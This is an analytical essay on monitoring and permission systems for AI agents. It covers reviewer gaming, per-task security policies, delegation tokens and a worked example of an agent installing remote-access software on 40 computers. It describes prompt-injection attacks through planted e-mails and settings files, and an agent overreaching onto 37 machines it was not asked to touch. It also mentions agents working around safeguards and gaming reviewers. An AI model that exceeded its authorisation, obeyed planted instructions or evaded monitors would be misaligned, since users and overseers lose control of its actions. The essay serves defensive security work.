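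Published criteria help users understand why an action was blocked. OpenAI publishes Codex's review policy, and Claude Code will print its default rules on request. Software publishers used such criteria to find loopholes, and agents might too. The risk is small when ordinary code enforces an exact limit, since knowing that payments can go to only one account doesn't help an agent pay another. The risk is greater when a model has to judge whether a request sounds reasonable. Trębacz and colleagues say OpenAI watches for attempts by Codex to game its reviewer.

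Overrides cause trouble when they are too broad. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created standing permissions for shell commands, and many of those permissions allowed practically anything. Codex has a narrower override. According to OpenAI, a user can approve one refused action for a single retry, but the reviewer examines it again and can still refuse. If the user might be the attacker, someone else has to control the override.

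A software publisher that disagrees with Malwarebytes can appeal by e-mail and wait, because its program will still exist when the reply comes. If an AI agent's repair is blocked, the repair may be useless by the time an appeal is decided. The appeal can still correct the rule for future cases, and a company that keeps seeing the same mistaken block should change the rule instead of approving each case by hand.

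### A policy for each task

A user who consents to a task doesn't specify which tool calls the agent may make. Conseca, the system in Tsai and Bagdasarian's *Contextual Agent Security* (2025), has a language model write rules for this before the agent begins. The model receives the user's request, descriptions of the tools, and some trusted facts such as the user's e-mail contacts. It writes rules for that task alone and gives a reason for each. If someone asks an agent to answer urgent work e-mails, the rules might let it write to colleagues with "urgent" in the subject line but forbid it to delete anything. Ordinary code then checks each action against the rules. The model that writes the rules never reads incoming e-mails or the contents of files, so instructions planted there can't change them.

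This resembles Tschantz and colleagues' view that an action's purpose depends on the plan it belongs to, but it is easier to apply because the model only has to describe which actions could reasonably be part of the plan, not calculate the best plan.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 tasks involving files and e-mail. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks without any rules and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 under a fixed rule that forbade only deletion, and none under a rule against changing anything. They also planted an e-mail telling the agent to forward messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Without rules, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort e-mails. Conseca stopped this in every task except the one in which the user had told the agent to do whatever urgent e-mails requested. The test used only one planted message, and the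 prototype trusted file names, which an attacker can sometimes choose.

Rules written entirely in advance can't handle a request such as "refund the person who sent me money last week", because the agent has to look up the person and the amount. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the policy refer to earlier results. The agent must first list last week's transactions, and can then send money only to a sender on that list, and only the amount that sender paid.

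The researchers tested these policies by assuming that an attacker had taken complete control of the agent, then checking whether the attacker could still reach their goal under the policy. On 97 short tasks, the policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks, depending on the model that wrote them, while a simple list of permitted tools ruled out 83% to 87%. On 108 longer tasks, where the attacks used tools that the task itself needed, the policies ruled out 65% and the list 32%. The agent completed almost as many tasks with a policy as without one. However, writing each policy for the longer tasks took about two and a half minutes on average, which is far too long for a quick repair.

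An administrator would probably get worse results than these. Tiffany and colleagues switched off a tool that could run any Python program and required policies to specify which shell commands were allowed, because a rule about a tool's inputs can't easily limit what an arbitrary program does. Administrators' agents do much of their work through such programs. Most of the remaining attacks depended on the meaning of a text, such as false information in a report the agent was supposed to write.

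Sapien also takes the user's request at face value. A malicious request produces a policy that permits the malicious task, and a vague one produces a broad policy. "Fix remote support", for example, doesn't specify a product, a server or a number of machines.

*Trident* (2026) limits the damage from a vague request by setting a fixed ceiling on what an agent may do in any task. A model selects narrower rules for each task from prepared templates. If the agent needs more access, the user has to confirm an amendment, which can't exceed the ceiling. For remote support, the ceiling might allow only the company's usual product, connected to the company's own server, while the task's rules might at first cover the machines the user named. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes how an agent's permissions are often left to a user who may know little about security.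 The ceiling helps with this because a company's security staff can write it once for everyone.

Training can reduce how often an agent reaches such limits. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes an agent trained to use no more access than its task needs. On 200 tasks of kinds not included in its training, the agent behaved safely in all 1,020 runs. The untrained model, given the same written instructions, behaved safely in 689. The researchers chose the most stable of three training runs, so a typical result may be worse.

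### Recording who gave permission

Agents often act through their users' logins, as *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points out, so other services can't distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. The proposed remedy is a digital token that identifies both. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes one token for the user, one for the agent, and a delegation token, signed by the user, that lists what the agent may do and when the permission expires. An investigator could then establish that an agent installed a program and whose permission the agent was using.

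Agents also hand work to other agents, and permissions can widen at each handover. *AIP* (2026) proposes a chain of signed tokens in which each agent can pass on narrower permission than it received, but not wider. Speed is no obstacle, since checking a simple token took 0.049 milliseconds in the faster of two versions, and the whole system added 0.086% to the running time of a real group of agents. The system rejected all 600 attacks in the researchers' tests. However, a valid chain proves only that somebody granted the permission, not that the action serves the original request. An intruder with a stolen login could also start a valid chain.

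*Provable Authority* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's permission against the organisation's record of who may approve what, the same record that covers human staff. It enforces limits on each transaction and on the total, then issues a single-use credential. If a technician could approve ten installations a day, the system would stop an agent at the eleventh, even if the agent requested them one at a time.

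Companies also need to withdraw permission when someone leaves. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a method that keeps a shared agent running as long as at least one independent grant of permission remains, so one employee's resignation doesn't cut off a whole department. But the agent must not finish the former employee's tasks under a colleague's permission, so the record has to link each action to a particular grant.

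None of this is standard yet. According to *AI Identity* (2026), the lack of a common format for delegation chains is holding back adoption by companies. In February, the US standards agency NIST published a draft on the subject, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

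### Four labels and 40 machines

Even with complete records, a single verdict of "harmless" or "malicious" would lose information that a monitor needs. Some antivirus companies already use more than one label. F-Secure gives a program a type based on what it can do, then uses the type to decide whether the program is harmful or potentially unwanted. *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (2026) lists the Codex reviewer's separate entries for the kind of action, its risk, how far the user authorised it, the decision and the reason, but none for intent.

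An invented case shows what separate labels add. A technician asks an agent to "fix remote support". The agent runs the same command on 40 computers, installing a remote-access service that takes the address of its controlling server from a settings file. The facts could be any of these:

1. **Approved repair.** A support ticket lists the 40 computers, where an update broke the company's usual product. The settings file contains the company's own server.
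2. **Overreach.** The technician mentioned three broken computers. The agent found 37 others with an old version and decided to replace those too, using the company's server.
3. **Planted instructions.** The agent copied the settings file from a web page that promised a solution. Nobody at the company recognises the server.
4. **Suspicious request.** The request came from the technician's account at three in the morning, with a settings file for an unfamiliar server and instructions to hide the service and turn off logging.

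| Facts | What the agent did | Authorised? | Possible severity | What is known of intent | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved repair | Gave the company remote access to 40 computers | Yes, for all 40 | Moderate | The ticket supports an honest repair | Allow |
| Overreach | Gave the company remote access to 40 computers | For three only | Moderate | The agent seems to be helping | Ask about the other 37 |
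| Planted instructions | Gave a stranger remote access to 40 computers | The repair, but not the stranger's access | Critical | The technician is probably innocent; the page's author is unknown | Block |
| Suspicious request | Gave a stranger hidden remote access to 40 computers | No evidence beyond the account itself | Critical | Unknown, with signs of concealment | Block and report to security staff |

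The monitor has to apply these labels before the command runs. The command's text doesn't show which label applies, so the monitor must read the settings file and compare the server's address with the company's own.

A monitor that checks only for malice would let the overreach through. A monitor with a single label for "unauthorised" would treat the overreach like the suspicious request, even though a question would settle the overreach and the suspicious request needs an investigation. Authorisation should also be rated separately for each computer, because a single rating of "medium" for the overreach would hide that three installations are authorised and 37 are not.

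When the monitor blocks the planted instructions, the agent can try again with the company's server. It should also tell the technician about the web page, whose author may be an attacker or may just have left a private address in a tutorial. For the suspicious request, someone in security should telephone the technician, because an intruder may control the technician's account. The technician may also be dishonest, or may be running an approved test of the company's defences, so intent should stay labelled "unknown" until somebody finds out.

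Intent therefore matters little in deciding whether to stop an action. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about auto mode, which blocks a dangerous action whatever its cause. Intent matters more in deciding whom to tell and what to investigate.

The threshold for blocking can also fall as the number of computers rises. Suppose that a wrong block costs $50 and that an intruder with control of one computer would do $25,000 of damage. The blocking formula, B / (B + H), gives a threshold of about 0.2% for one installation. For all 40 together, the possible damage is $1,000,000 and the threshold is about 0.005%, if one block stops the whole batch. A monitor that judges the 40 commands separately, without adding up the possible damage, will block too rarely. Even for the approved repair, it would be safer for the agent to try one computer first, since a faulty installer could cut off support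 to all 40.

The reasons given for labels also need checking. *Guardian Output Schema* gives an example in which Codex's reviewer refuses a command that would add an account to the administrators' group. The refusal is sensible, but the reviewer says the command changes the system's list of accounts, when it actually changes the list of groups. An investigator who relied on that explanation would look in the wrong file.

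### When a developer judges its own agent

Malwarebytes stood to gain customers by flagging Enigma's products too readily. A developer that monitors its own agents is instead tempted to block too little, because every block interrupts work that customers are paying for. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly by reporting that its business users complete about 25% more code changes. Complaints also encourage leniency. Enigma sued over a label it considered false, but an agent's users complain when a mistaken block interrupts them and may not notice a mistaken approval until something breaks. The developer does have a reason to prevent serious damage, which would harm its reputation.

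Developers also publish comparisons with their rivals. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs for the prompt-injection test in which no attack succeeded against Claude in auto mode. In the same test, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review on and 19.03% with it off, so Auto-review prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The comparison with Claude mostly reflects how well the underlying models resist planted instructions, rather than which company has the better monitor. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, so they did not obviously favour Anthropic. But the test left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions, and OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

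A company that uses agents can rely less on the developer's judgement by running a second monitor from a firm with no agent sales to protect. But that firm could judge only what the developer let it see. OpenAI lets companies export Codex records that include users' prompts, approval decisions and the results of tool calls. It doesn't list the model's private reasoning, which is sometimes the only place where an agent states that it is working around a safeguard.
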